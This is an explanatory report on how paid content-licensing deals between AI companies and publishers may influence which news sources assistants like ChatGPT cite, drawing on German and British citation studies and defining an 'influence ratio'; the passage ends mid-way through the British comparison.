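# Paid data feeds and their influence on what AI assistants believe and say

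## How a supplier's text reaches an AI assistant's answer

The makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need a great deal of text to build and run them. They collected most of it from the open web, largely without paying. Since 2023 they have also signed contracts with publishers, news agencies, online platforms and data firms. Under such a contract, the AI company receives a continuing supply of text or data, usually for money. This supply is a paid feed, and whoever provides it is the supplier. News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for five years for $250 million, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). OpenAI also has agreements with the German publisher Axel Springer, the Associated Press news agency and the discussion site Reddit.

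Paid data deals are formally about access and copyright, but they could also shape what millions of people read about a strike or an election. An assistant's answers depend on the text available to it, so a supplier could have more influence if its text arrives more completely or ranks higher. The extent of that influence depends on how the text reaches the assistant.

### Training, retrieval and live data

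A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's knowledge stays fixed after training and can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) compares training to an engineering student's years of working through textbooks.

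One supplier's articles are a tiny part of a model's training data. Legal scholar Matthew Sag's *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) estimates that any single work contributes approximately nothing to a modern training corpus. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. A supplier may matter more on a narrow subject, such as a town council about which a regional paper has written most of what exists. After this initial training, companies train the model further on much smaller, selected material, a stage known as post-training, where a supplier's text could count for more. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that post-training improves the accuracy of answers about a publisher's content, according to Digiday's *What The Washington Post’s deal with OpenAI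 says about the future*. Models do retain news in their weights. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four assistants' models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off, and all four showed extensive knowledge of Canadian current events.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When someone asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents called the retrieval pool. A supplier's article can affect an answer minutes after publication, and the effect stops when the article leaves the pool. Text used in training can affect answers until the company replaces the model, even if the supplier's contract ended long before.

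With a live database connection, the assistant sends a structured request and gets back a value instead of a document, such as a share price or a free table at eight o'clock. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) mentions partnerships with data providers for weather, stocks and sports, and its *Searching the web with ChatGPT* names OpenTable, Resy and Yelp as the sources of restaurant availability. Such a supplier has nearly complete control over a narrow fact. It also affects what the assistant leaves out, because reservation times appear only for restaurants that at least one of the three booking companies has information about.

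### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The retrieval route is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone asks an assistant why train drivers are on strike, for example, the system first looks up documents and then writes an answer from them.

Long before a user asks a question, the operator gathers documents, cuts them into passages and builds an index of them. A contract could affect whether a supplier's documents are included. It adds little for an ordinary open website, since OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* states that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search. The site only has to allow OpenAI's search crawler, a program that collects pages. A separate crawler gathers pages for training, and a publisher can block one and allow the other. A contract matters much more for a newspaper that blocks crawlers or keeps its articles behind a paywall.

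The system usually rewrites the user's question as a search query. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks about the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein named CCR8. ChatGPT might turn this into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", send it to a search provider, and follow up with narrower queries after reading the first results. A supplier's contract has little effect on the rewriting, but it could affect where the query goes if the operator sends news questions to a partner's feed as well as to general search.

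The search then returns candidate documents. Tang and colleagues describe two main methods. Sparse retrieval matches exact words, so it is good at finding names. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's, so it also finds text that makes the same point in other words. Many systems run both and merge the results.

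That leaves far more text than the model can use well, so a ranking step cuts it down. In the design that *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) sets out, a second program, the reranker, orders the candidates and selects a subset, and the model sees only that subset. This is the most valuable point at which a contract could act, and the hardest for an outsider to inspect. OpenAI states that ChatGPT ranks results on multiple factors meant to surface relevant, reliable information and that it guarantees nobody a placement. Its help page does not list the factors. John Monterubio, a media lawyer, told Digiday that he expects deals to become "the new form of SEO marketing and ad buying", in which publishers try to appear higher in results. (SEO, search engine optimisation, is the trade of getting web pages to rank well.)

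Next, the system puts the chosen passages into the prompt, the text the model works from. A contract could determine whether the prompt includes all of a paywalled article or just the headline and opening lines. If the prompt contains one full article about the strike and four headlines, the model's answer will mostly follow the full article's account.

The model then writes the answer, and the assistant attaches citations. The contract can govern how the assistant quotes the text, names the source and treats links. An assistant may read a page without citing it. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports a study by the marketing firm AirOps in which only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved appeared in the final answer. Pachal points out that an uncited page may still have shaped the answer. The channel also seems to matter. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites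 One Page Over Another*, an analysis of 1.4 million prompts by a company that sells SEO tools, found that ChatGPT cited 88% of the pages from its general search channel, 12% of those from its news channel and about 2% of those from its Reddit channel. The two firms' figures are hard to reconcile, probably because they count retrieval differently.

Newer assistants go through these steps several times. The model determines whether to search, processes the results, and uses them to choose the next query. An article that ranks high in the first round can therefore influence later rounds.

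The French consultancy Resoneo saw no difference in how OpenAI's in-house search index handled pages from licensed partners and pages from hundreds of outlets without a deal. In work covered by Search Engine Journal, it read 1,249 ChatGPT answers from July 2026 and examined pages from the index, which held a title and about 200 characters of each page. Partners' articles reach OpenAI by feed and other sites' pages by crawler, but both came in the same format, at the same length and equally fresh. Resoneo did not test whether a licence makes a citation more likely, which matters most for influence.

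### What a model believes and what it says with a document in front of it

A model belief is a claim that a model asserts consistently from its trained weights, without looking anything up. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A researcher can find out what a model believes about the strike by switching off search and asking in several wordings. An answer with search on may be quite different, because it draws on both the weights and the text that the ranking step selected.

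*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict. A document may contradict the model's stored knowledge, two documents may contradict each other, or the stored knowledge may be inconsistent, so that the model answers a reworded question differently.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments on how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021, researchers gave seven models passages in which the correct name had been replaced with a wrong one, and the models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, another team wrote fluent passages arguing for a false claim, and models that saw one such passage changed their answer about 96% of the time. The experiments used different generations of models, so the writing may not explain the whole gap. But a news article is much more like the fluent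 passages than the ones with a swapped name.

A document's influence also depends on the other documents the model sees. A model that first sees a document supporting its stored answer tends to resist a later one that contradicts it. When many retrieved passages agree, models stop relying on stored knowledge almost entirely. A supplier that fills four of the five places in the prompt therefore gets four times the space of a single passage and also removes most of the model's resistance.

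*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, reports that documents influence models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. News contains many such facts. But a model's weights contain no account of events after its training ended, so it has only the documents to rely on. A feed of current news is therefore most likely to determine an answer about those events.

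### Training rights, display rights and payment per use

Contracts follow the same division. A training right lets the AI company train a model on the supplier's content, a display right lets it quote or summarise that content in answers, and some contracts grant both. Digiday noted that the deals OpenAI announced with Axel Springer in December 2023 and with Time in June 2024 explicitly covered training, while the 2025 announcements for the Guardian and the Washington Post described only summaries, quotes and links. The 2025 contracts may still permit training, even though the announcements didn't mention it. According to the marketing agency Foundation, the display terms of the Indian Express Group's September 2026 deal let ChatGPT show summaries or excerpts of live and archived articles in seven languages, with attribution and a link.

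Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to pricing display and training rights as separate markets, because retrieval is useless without a model that learned to write from publishers' text. This is a good argument about fair payment, but the distinction still matters for influence because a display right can change an answer today, while a training right changes it slowly, if at all.

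Payment has changed too. Training deals usually bring a lump sum or a fixed yearly fee. For "grounding", the trade's word for basing an answer on retrieved text, Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing* lists payment per use, per query or per crawl, and shares of advertising revenue. In November 2026, the web company Yahoo joined a collective scheme called the Internet Licensing Collective. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, explains that Yahoo pays one blanket fee tied to revenue, and publishers of any size can join and receive a share based on use. According to an excerpt reproduced by Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, checking a fact against an article may earn its publisher less than displaying detailed results with a credit.

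These terms create different incentives. After a flat fee, every further use of the supplier's text is free, which gives the AI company a reason to rely on it. Under payment per use, each citation adds to the bill, so a free source that is nearly as good becomes more attractive. A contract of this kind could therefore reduce a supplier's presence in answers. This is an inference from incentives, and nobody outside the companies can easily check whether ranking responds to them.

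### A market moving from archives to current content

Rob Kelly, a former manager of content licensing, keeps the most detailed public list. His June update, *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026), counted 91 public deals, including 48 for news and 24 with OpenAI. The Media Copilot reported that the count had reached 99 by September 2026. *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026), from the research firm Outsell, records more than 90. Kelly cites a former Meta dealmaker who guesses that there may be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

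Kelly's count of deals for attribution or live access rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 for 2026. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in only roughly 40 to 50% of announced deals. Companies that already hold years of scraped text have less need of another archive, but they still need current news to answer questions about recent events.

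Observers disagree about whether the market is still growing. Kelly saw it accelerating in June, while Pachal wrote in October that the big agreements appeared to be slowing and quoted a publishing executive whose talks had nearly stopped. Large media companies have kept signing deals. CNN reached a multiyear agreement with Google in October as part of a pilot programme of 400 publications (Sicurella, 2026, *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*). The magazine publisher Condé Nast signed with Meta in November (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

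The terms of data deals mostly remain secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed amount for 57 of 73 publicly known deals. Almost no small outlets have direct deals, according to Brookings. An assistant that favoured its licensed suppliers would therefore also favour large publishers, so anyone measuring the effect of licensing has to separate it from the effect of publisher size.

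### When influence is disproportionate

A supplier's citation share is the fraction of all links or named sources in a given set of answers that go to that supplier. A large share is not necessarily disproportionate, because a large newspaper that reports well ought to have one. Judging whether a share is disproportionate requires a comparison, and at least three are possible.

Comparing a newspaper's share of citations with its audience share shows whether the assistant cites it more than the public reads it. Audience figures are fairly easy to get, but popularity is a poor measure of expertise. Comparing the citation share with the newspaper's share of the relevant articles available shows whether the assistant cites it more often than a random draw from that pool would. This is fairer to specialists, but it rewards publishers for producing many thin articles instead of a few good ones.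 The last comparison uses the newspaper's citation share when the same system answers the same questions without the feed. Only this comparison isolates the contract's effect, but it requires deciding whether to remove the articles entirely or leave them in the pool as ordinary web pages.

The influence ratio puts the comparison into one number:

influence ratio = citation share ÷ share under the stated comparison

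A ratio of 1 means the supplier is cited exactly as often as the comparison predicts. For example, an invented newspaper, the Courier, has a contract with an assistant. Researchers ask the assistant 1,000 questions about national politics. The answers contain 5,000 links, of which 600 go to the Courier, so its citation share is 12%.

| Comparison | The Courier's share under it | Influence ratio |
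|---|---|---|
| Audience: share of the public's online news reading | 8% | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 |
| Supply: share of relevant articles in the pool | 15% | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 |
| Same assistant, same questions, no feed | 10% | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 |

The contract raised the Courier's share of links by a fifth, from 10% to 12%. A rival could correctly complain that the assistant cites the Courier 50% more than its readership warrants, and the Courier could correctly answer that it wrote 15% of the coverage but gets only 12% of the links. Neither comparison measures the contract's effect. With 500 links in each run instead of 5,000, a gap between 10% and 12% could easily be chance. If the Courier had blocked all crawlers before it signed, its share without the feed would be zero and the ratio of the two shares would be undefined, so the gain in percentage points would be the better measure.

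The one large published figure comes from the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by two marketing firms, OtterlyAI and PressRanger. It found that news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal get 48% more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one. The study compares different publishers, so it cannot show how the same publisher would have fared without its contract. OpenAI mostly signed large, well-known publishers, which might have collected more citations anyway.

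The ratio also misses influence that leaves no link, such as an uncited page that shaped the wording or a claim that came from the model's weights. Even for links, outsiders cannot switch a feed off to see what changes, so they have to look for a version of the system that might lack it. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compares ChatGPT's web interface with its API, the connection through which programmers use the model, to test whether publishers with licences are systematically privileged. Such a comparison approximates switching the feed off only if the two versions differ in little else.

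## OpenAI, Axel Springer and German news answers

OpenAI has a licensing contract with Axel Springer, which owns two of Germany's best-known news brands, the tabloid Bild and the conservative daily Welt. OpenAI describes Axel Springer as the first publisher with which it integrated journalism more deeply into its products. Researchers in Hamburg later compared the sources ChatGPT cites in its public web interface with those it cites through the API, and another German study compared ChatGPT with four rival assistants. Both studies found Axel Springer's titles unusually prominent in ChatGPT. The contract may be the reason, but ChatGPT's web interface also favours large German outlets that have no contract.

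### What the contract granted

OpenAI and Axel Springer announced their partnership on 13 December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT users would receive summaries of selected articles from Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider, including paywalled articles. The answers would name the source and link to the full article. OpenAI could also train its models on Axel Springer's content, and the partnership would support the publisher's own AI ventures.

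According to the news report *OpenAI to pay Politico, Business Insider publisher for content in landmark deal*, Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content, said that ChatGPT could summarise an article as soon as Axel Springer published it, and that the content would start to appear in the first quarter of 2024. Speed is valuable in breaking news, when few other outlets have covered an event.

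The report also quotes an unnamed source familiar with the deal, who said that Axel Springer's content would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's search results to bring the publisher readers and subscribers. The joint announcement contains no such promise. If the source was right, the contract affected how ChatGPT ranked search results as well as its access to the text.

Neither company disclosed the price. Bloomberg reported a three-year deal worth tens of millions of euros, according to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024).

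Fortune (2023) reported that the deal was not exclusive, so Axel Springer could sell the same articles to other AI companies. An AI company can also agree to license only one publisher in a given language. Such an agreement would matter more for influence, because it would keep competing publishers' paywalled articles out of the retrieval pool. *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the newspaper Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa as OpenAI's exclusive providers of French- and Spanish-language news under March 2024 agreements.

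### The Preferred Publisher Program

In 2024, the trade magazine Adweek obtained a slide deck in which OpenAI pitched a Preferred Publisher Program to news companies. Adweek reported that members would get "priority placement" and "richer brand expression" in ChatGPT conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"*, which summarises Adweek's report, lists Axel Springer among the members, along with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Le Monde and the American magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith. OpenAI offered them payments that depended partly on how many people viewed their content. In return it wanted their archives for training and access to their current articles, and Adweek's sources said the current articles were the main point.

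The two quoted promises would have different effects. "Richer brand expression" concerns how a publisher's name and links look. The deck described links that open on hover, links attached to words in the answer, and quotations set into the text. These could bring a publisher more clicks without adding citations. "Priority placement" is more ambiguous. It could mean that ChatGPT chooses a member's article over a competitor's, which would raise the member's citation share. It could also mean that ChatGPT chooses its sources on merit and then shows the member's link at the top, which would leave the citation share unchanged.

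Paying publishers by views gives them a direct interest in being shown prominently. It also gives OpenAI a reason to show members less often, as any payment per use does, unless the contract requires otherwise. But OpenAI wanted more people to browse with ChatGPT at the time, so it might have accepted the extra cost. By the deck's estimate, about a quarter of users already browsed with it, and OpenAI expected most to do so eventually.

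An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Adweek that the company had had "productive conversations and partnerships" with many publishers, but said the account contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". In the quoted reply, the spokesperson did not specify which promises were wrong. The deck is also older than ChatGPT search, which OpenAI began to release in October 2024 and in which it now guarantees nobody a placement. The deck is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI considered selling to publishers, but much weaker evidence of how ChatGPT ranks sources today. In a trial on 1 November 2024, a journalist at Poynter (2024) found that only 32 of the first 100 links in ChatGPT's answers came from newsrooms or sites without an OpenAI deal, but these were one person's searches, mostly about the American election.

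Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, gave the company's account of how it chose partners at a publishers' congress in Marseille in June 2026. *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers* (Tobitt, 2026), published by the trade site Press Gazette, reported his remarks. Shetty said OpenAI had looked at the markets where many people used ChatGPT and decided it needed "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each before it launched search there. He said it also preferred publishers that wanted to build OpenAI's technology into their own work. Shetty acknowledged that these criteria would fit many of the publishers in the room, most of which had no deal.

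This account fits the later partners better than Axel Springer, which signed ten months before ChatGPT search appeared. But it confirms that OpenAI picked publishers it already considered trusted, which makes them hard to compare with other publishers. Choosing a few partners per market could also concentrate any advantage. Axel Springer is the only German company among the 14 licensing partners Tobitt names, so it may receive most of the benefit in German news if ChatGPT favours partners.

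### The Hamburg study

For *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions for German-speaking countries over five weeks. The study had four conditions. It tested both ChatGPT's web interface and its API, each with ordinary requests for news and with prompts that specifically asked for a broad mix of sources.

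The two interfaces cited very different sources. The table uses the figures in The Decoder's report on the study.

| Measure | Web interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| Welt and Bild together, share of references | about 13% | about 2% |
| Rank of welt.de among cited sites | 1st | 61st |
| Rank of bild.de | 5th | 158th |
| Public broadcasters, share of sources | 34.6% | 12.2% |
| Overlap with the most-used German news media | 45.5% | 27.3% |

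The API cited reference works and small specialist sites much more often than the web interface did. Encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia received almost 15% of the API's citations, and the Deutsche Handwerks Zeitung, a newspaper for the skilled trades, appeared far more often there than in the web interface. The differences between the interfaces were statistically significant.

If the API stands in for ChatGPT without the feed, the influence ratio for the two Axel Springer titles is:

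13% ÷ 2% = 6.5

The web interface cited them six and a half times as often, a gain of 11 percentage points. Both percentages are rounded, and a small error in the 2% changes the ratio a lot, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 9. The change in share is a better guide than the fall from 1st to 61st place, because many small sites with nearly equal numbers of citations can lie between two ranks.

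### How much of the gap the licence explains

Licensed content may account for part of the ratio of 6.5. The 2023 announcement promised summaries to "ChatGPT users" and did not mention programmers who use the API, so the API may have had no access to Axel Springer's paywalled text. But OpenAI has not explained why the interfaces differ, and they could also use different models, instructions or search settings.

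*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared the sources behind AI product recommendations in several assistants' public interfaces and APIs. The two differed in whether they displayed sources at all, which sites and pages appeared, and the mix of source types within an answer. The paper concludes that an API is not a proxy for what consumers see. News licences have little to do with which phone to buy, so a large gap between an interface and its API can arise without them.

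The Hamburg figures give a similar reason for caution. Germany's public broadcasters have no contract like Axel Springer's, yet their share was also higher on the web (34.6%) than through the API (12.2%), a ratio of 2.8. Something other than a licence evidently leads the web interface to cite established news organisations more often, and Welt and Bild also belong to that group.

The broadcasters offer a rough way to separate the two effects. Suppose that this general preference multiplied Axel Springer's share by 2.8, as it did the broadcasters'. Its titles would then have risen from 2% to about 5.7% of references on the web. They actually reached 13%, which is 2.3 times as much:

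6.5 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.3

On this estimate, the licence could account for about 7 of the 11 percentage points, and the preference for established media for the rest. Because of rounding, the remaining factor could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.2. The calculation also assumes that The Decoder's percentages for Axel Springer and for the broadcasters are shares of the same total.

Public broadcasters are an imperfect comparison, and the error could go either way. Their articles are free to read, while many of Axel Springer's are behind a paywall. Paywalled text is normally harder for a search system to use, so without a contract Axel Springer might have gained less than the broadcasters did, which would make 2.3 too low. But the web interface may favour commercial sites with large online audiences even more than it favours broadcasters. In that case 2.3 is too high, and the licence may explain little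 or nothing. A large commercial German news site without an OpenAI contract would be a better comparison.

The study's abstract reports a higher presence of licensed outlets on the web, but no clear or consistent pattern in the use of traditional journalistic outlets. The most natural reading of the Axel Springer figures is that the contract had some effect, because the broadcasters' gain accounts for less than half of the gap. The study cannot establish this, since nobody switched the feed off for comparison.

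If the deal does lead ChatGPT to cite Welt more, the reason could be that the contract lets it read articles it could not otherwise use, or that its ranking step places a partner's article above an equally good one from elsewhere. A competitor could remove the first advantage by opening its articles to OpenAI's crawler, but could not remove the second. The Hamburg figures do not distinguish between the two explanations. Resoneo saw no special treatment of partners' pages in OpenAI's search index in July 2026, which makes a difference in basic indexing less likely but does not rule out preferential ranking.

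### Political leaning and requests for diversity

The Hamburg researchers found no overall shift to the right in ChatGPT's sources, though heavier use of Axel Springer's two German titles, which are conservative, might have caused one. They rated the political leaning of the cited outlets on a seven-point scale. The Decoder reports scores between 3.89 and 3.98, not meaningfully different from the German population's average.

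This is reassuring about the overall selection, but such an average is not very sensitive. Suppose two newspapers stand one point to the right of all other cited outlets, and their share of references rises from 2% to 13%. The average then moves by only 0.11 points. A supplier can therefore become the most-cited source in the country while the average hardly changes, particularly if ChatGPT also cites more outlets on the other side.

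The scores also measure the leanings of outlets rather than of answers. One user asking about a pension reform may get an answer based mainly on a Welt article, while another gets one based on a left-leaning paper. The two balance out in the data, but neither user has read a balanced answer. Researchers would have to code the stance and framing of the answers to find out whether Axel Springer's prominence changes what ChatGPT tells people.

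The Hamburg team tested what happens when users ask ChatGPT for diverse sources, as someone worried about relying on one publisher might. These prompts produced 1.9 times as many sites in the web interface and 1.4 times as many through the API, but the additional sites included more hyper-partisan outlets and some propaganda. One was news-pravda.com, which reportedly has ties to the Russian government. ChatGPT also linked to sites that do not exist, such as news-site1.com, and to imitation news sites filled with AI-written text.

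The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may treat a source as diverse because its language differs from that of mainstream outlets. Such a rule would favor sites with extreme views or machine-written text, and would treat two serious newspapers that disagree about a tax as much the same. Whatever the cause, the request widened the pool of sources without screening them for reliability. An assistant could instead have drawn on regional papers or on established papers of different political leanings, which would have reduced its dependence on Axel Springer without sending readers to propaganda.

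### A later count across five assistants

A later German study, by the think tank Agora, compares ChatGPT with other companies' products, which avoids the problem of comparing a web interface with an API. Agora asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and the search assistant Perplexity for current news on domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration. It typically requested the day's latest developments on a topic, with links to the sources. The 675 prompts produced 4,811 citations of 554 sites, according to *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, a summary by the German communications agency Fink & Fuchs.

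Welt.de received 382 of these citations, more than any other site. In ChatGPT's answers, it appeared more often than the other nine sites in ChatGPT's top ten combined. The other assistants all cited a public broadcaster most often: Tagesschau for Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, ZDFheute for Claude, and Deutschlandfunk for Gemini. Agora suggests that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer may be one reason ChatGPT cited welt.de so often.

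The size of ChatGPT's preference for welt.de depends on whether all 382 citations of the site came from ChatGPT. If they did, welt.de received 49% of ChatGPT's 777 citations. But Fink & Fuchs describe 382 as the overall number, which suggests that it covers all five assistants. In that case, welt.de received about 8% of all citations and less than 49% of ChatGPT's, though its share of ChatGPT's was probably still large. If it received 3% of the other assistants' citations, for example, about 260 of the 382 would remain for ChatGPT, or roughly a third of its total. These percentages are approximate because the published totals for the five assistants add up to about 240 fewer than the overall total of 4,811.

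Agora's comparison answers one objection to the Hamburg study, that ChatGPT cited Welt so often only because its web interface prefers established journalism. The other assistants also relied on established journalism but cited different outlets most. The most useful comparison is Perplexity, which took 73% of its citations from journalistic sources, close to ChatGPT's 77%, but cited Tagesschau most.

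The five companies have different search systems as well as different contracts, which weakens the comparison. ChatGPT's system might favour welt.de because of the site's page structure, the speed of its updates or the number of other sites that link to it. The prompts may also have exaggerated the pattern, because questions about today's developments suit a publisher that delivers articles as soon as they appear, as Axel Springer's feed was meant to do. Welt.de's share might be much lower for questions about the history of German migration policy, for instance.

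The two German studies also used different prompts and different versions of ChatGPT, and the Hamburg figure covers Welt and Bild together, so the difference between 13% and a third or a half shouldn't be read as a trend. But in both studies ChatGPT's public product put welt.de first, while neither its own API nor any of the four rivals did. Differences between an interface and an API could explain the Hamburg result, and differences between search engines could explain Agora's. The contract is the simplest explanation for both results, so together they make a licence effect more likely than either study would alone.

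A publisher can receive a large share of ChatGPT's citations and still be credited with claims it never made. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citation.

### The end of the contract as a test

A before-and-after comparison would be much stronger evidence, but the first opportunity to make one would be at the end of the contract. Nobody can now make one for the start because there is no earlier citation share to compare with. ChatGPT did not yet credit publishers systematically in 2023, and Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) noted that OpenAI had never before detailed plans for attribution in ChatGPT's answers.

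That moment may be close. A three-year term would end on 13 December 2026 if it began with the announcement, or in early 2027 if it began when the articles first appeared in ChatGPT. No public report of a renewal or an end seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. In June, Tobitt still listed Axel Springer among OpenAI's licensing partners. OpenAI is willing to extend such deals. *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026) announced an extension with the magazine publisher Future on 3 December.

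Axel Springer and OpenAI also remain on good terms. The publisher gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Axel Springer Award in 2025. Anhold (2026), in *Axel Springer und die Techmilliardäre*, a critical article for the campaign group LobbyControl, asks whether a media company that honours technology billionaires can cover them independently. Axel Springer replied that it clearly separates business from editorial interests and that its editors alone decide what to publish. The companies' good relations make a renewal plausible, but the terms could change.

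If the contract did lapse, researchers could put the same German news questions to ChatGPT's web interface for several weeks before and after. A simple fall in Welt's and Bild's share would not be enough, because OpenAI often changes ChatGPT without notice and the news itself changes. Other German publishers in the same answers are not an ideal control either. When Welt loses a link, one of them usually gains it, so the comparison would count part of the effect twice. It would be better to follow Welt and Bild in other assistants over the same weeks:

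contract effect = (fall in their share in ChatGPT) − (fall in their share in other assistants)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that their share fell from 13% to 7% in ChatGPT and from 4% to 3% in Gemini and Perplexity. The estimated effect of the contract would be 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points. The estimate holds only if the other assistants keep the same access to Axel Springer's articles throughout, which is not certain because the publisher can also sign with their makers.

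The same test could distinguish access from preference if researchers counted citations of free and paywalled articles separately. If only the paywalled articles disappeared from ChatGPT's answers, the contract had mainly bought access. If ChatGPT also cited the free articles less often, although it could still read them, the ranking step had probably favoured Axel Springer as a partner. This works only if Axel Springer continues to allow OpenAI's search crawler after the contract ends, because blocking it would remove both kinds of article from the answers.

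No change at all would suggest that ChatGPT cites Welt for reasons unrelated to the contract, provided the feed had really stopped. The test would not measure the effect of the training right, which can outlast the contract. Researchers would need several weeks of data from both before and after the contract ended, because the diversity and concentration of ChatGPT's sources changed from week to week in the Hamburg data. They would have to collect the earlier data themselves, because the Hamburg and Agora figures come from older versions of ChatGPT and would make a poor baseline.

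A renewal would rule out this test, but another might be possible in Britain. Axel Springer completed its purchase of The Telegraph on 30 June 2026, according to *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal* (Tobitt, 2026). If OpenAI's licence came to include the paper, researchers could compare how often ChatGPT cited it before and after the takeover. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, provides a baseline because it found The Telegraph in 4% of ChatGPT's news answers before the takeover. Whether the licence covers the paper is not public. Common ownership does not guarantee that it does, since OpenAI's contract with the Financial Times excluded the other brands of its Japanese parent, Nikkei.

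## British news answers: licensed, unlicensed and blocked publishers

In Britain, the Guardian has a contract with OpenAI, while the BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers. In late 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) counted how often four AI tools cited each of them. ChatGPT cited the Guardian most and never cited the BBC, but Google's Gemini gave nearly the same result without OpenAI's contract, so the contract may not be why the Guardian came first. Larger counts, covering hundreds of publishers, also find that OpenAI's partners do well on ChatGPT, but they do about as well on other companies' tools.

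### One hundred questions to four tools

IPPR put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR switched off personalisation and analysed more than 2,500 links, counting only those in the text of an answer because a link at the bottom may not have contributed to it.

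| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Answers citing that outlet | Its share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |

Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 questions, so its 52.5% is 32 answers. In ChatGPT's answers, Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times appeared most often after the Guardian. GB News appeared in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

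The Guardian lets OpenAI use its reporting in ChatGPT and in return gets access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, according to Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI*. Tobitt reports that the Guardian also receives compensation.

In its reply to IPPR, reported in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI called itself "the only major AI company to enter partnerships with leading UK publishers". It said that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources relevant to the question, and that the company respects the choice of publishers like BBC News that do not want their content used. This explains the BBC's absence but does not show whether a licence makes a citation more likely, although IPPR lists licensing agreements among the reasons the tools' sources differ.

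### Google's payments to the Guardian

Google was almost certainly paying the Guardian, so Gemini is probably not a fair stand-in for ChatGPT without a contract. In *Guardian takes Google cash and signs up to News Showcase*, Ponsford (2022) reported that the newspaper had joined Google's Showcase scheme in Britain. Under Showcase, Google pays publishers a monthly fee to maintain a feed of headlines, pictures and links on Google News and Discover, its page of suggested articles. Ponsford estimated the Guardian's British deal at more than £5 million a year.

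These payments are a weak explanation for Gemini's preference for the Guardian. They were for panels in other Google products, and the Guardian's competitors were being paid too. Press Gazette reported that Google had signed every national newspaper publisher in the UK. Google's separate paid AI pilot with the Guardian and other publishers came too late to affect IPPR's test. Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced it in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* on 10 December, after the test had finished. The features they described were for Google News, and they did not name the Guardian among the organisations supplying real-time information to Gemini.

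Gemini is therefore a usable comparison, though not a clean one. With Gemini as the baseline, the Guardian's influence ratio on ChatGPT is:

27% ÷ 37% ≈ 0.7

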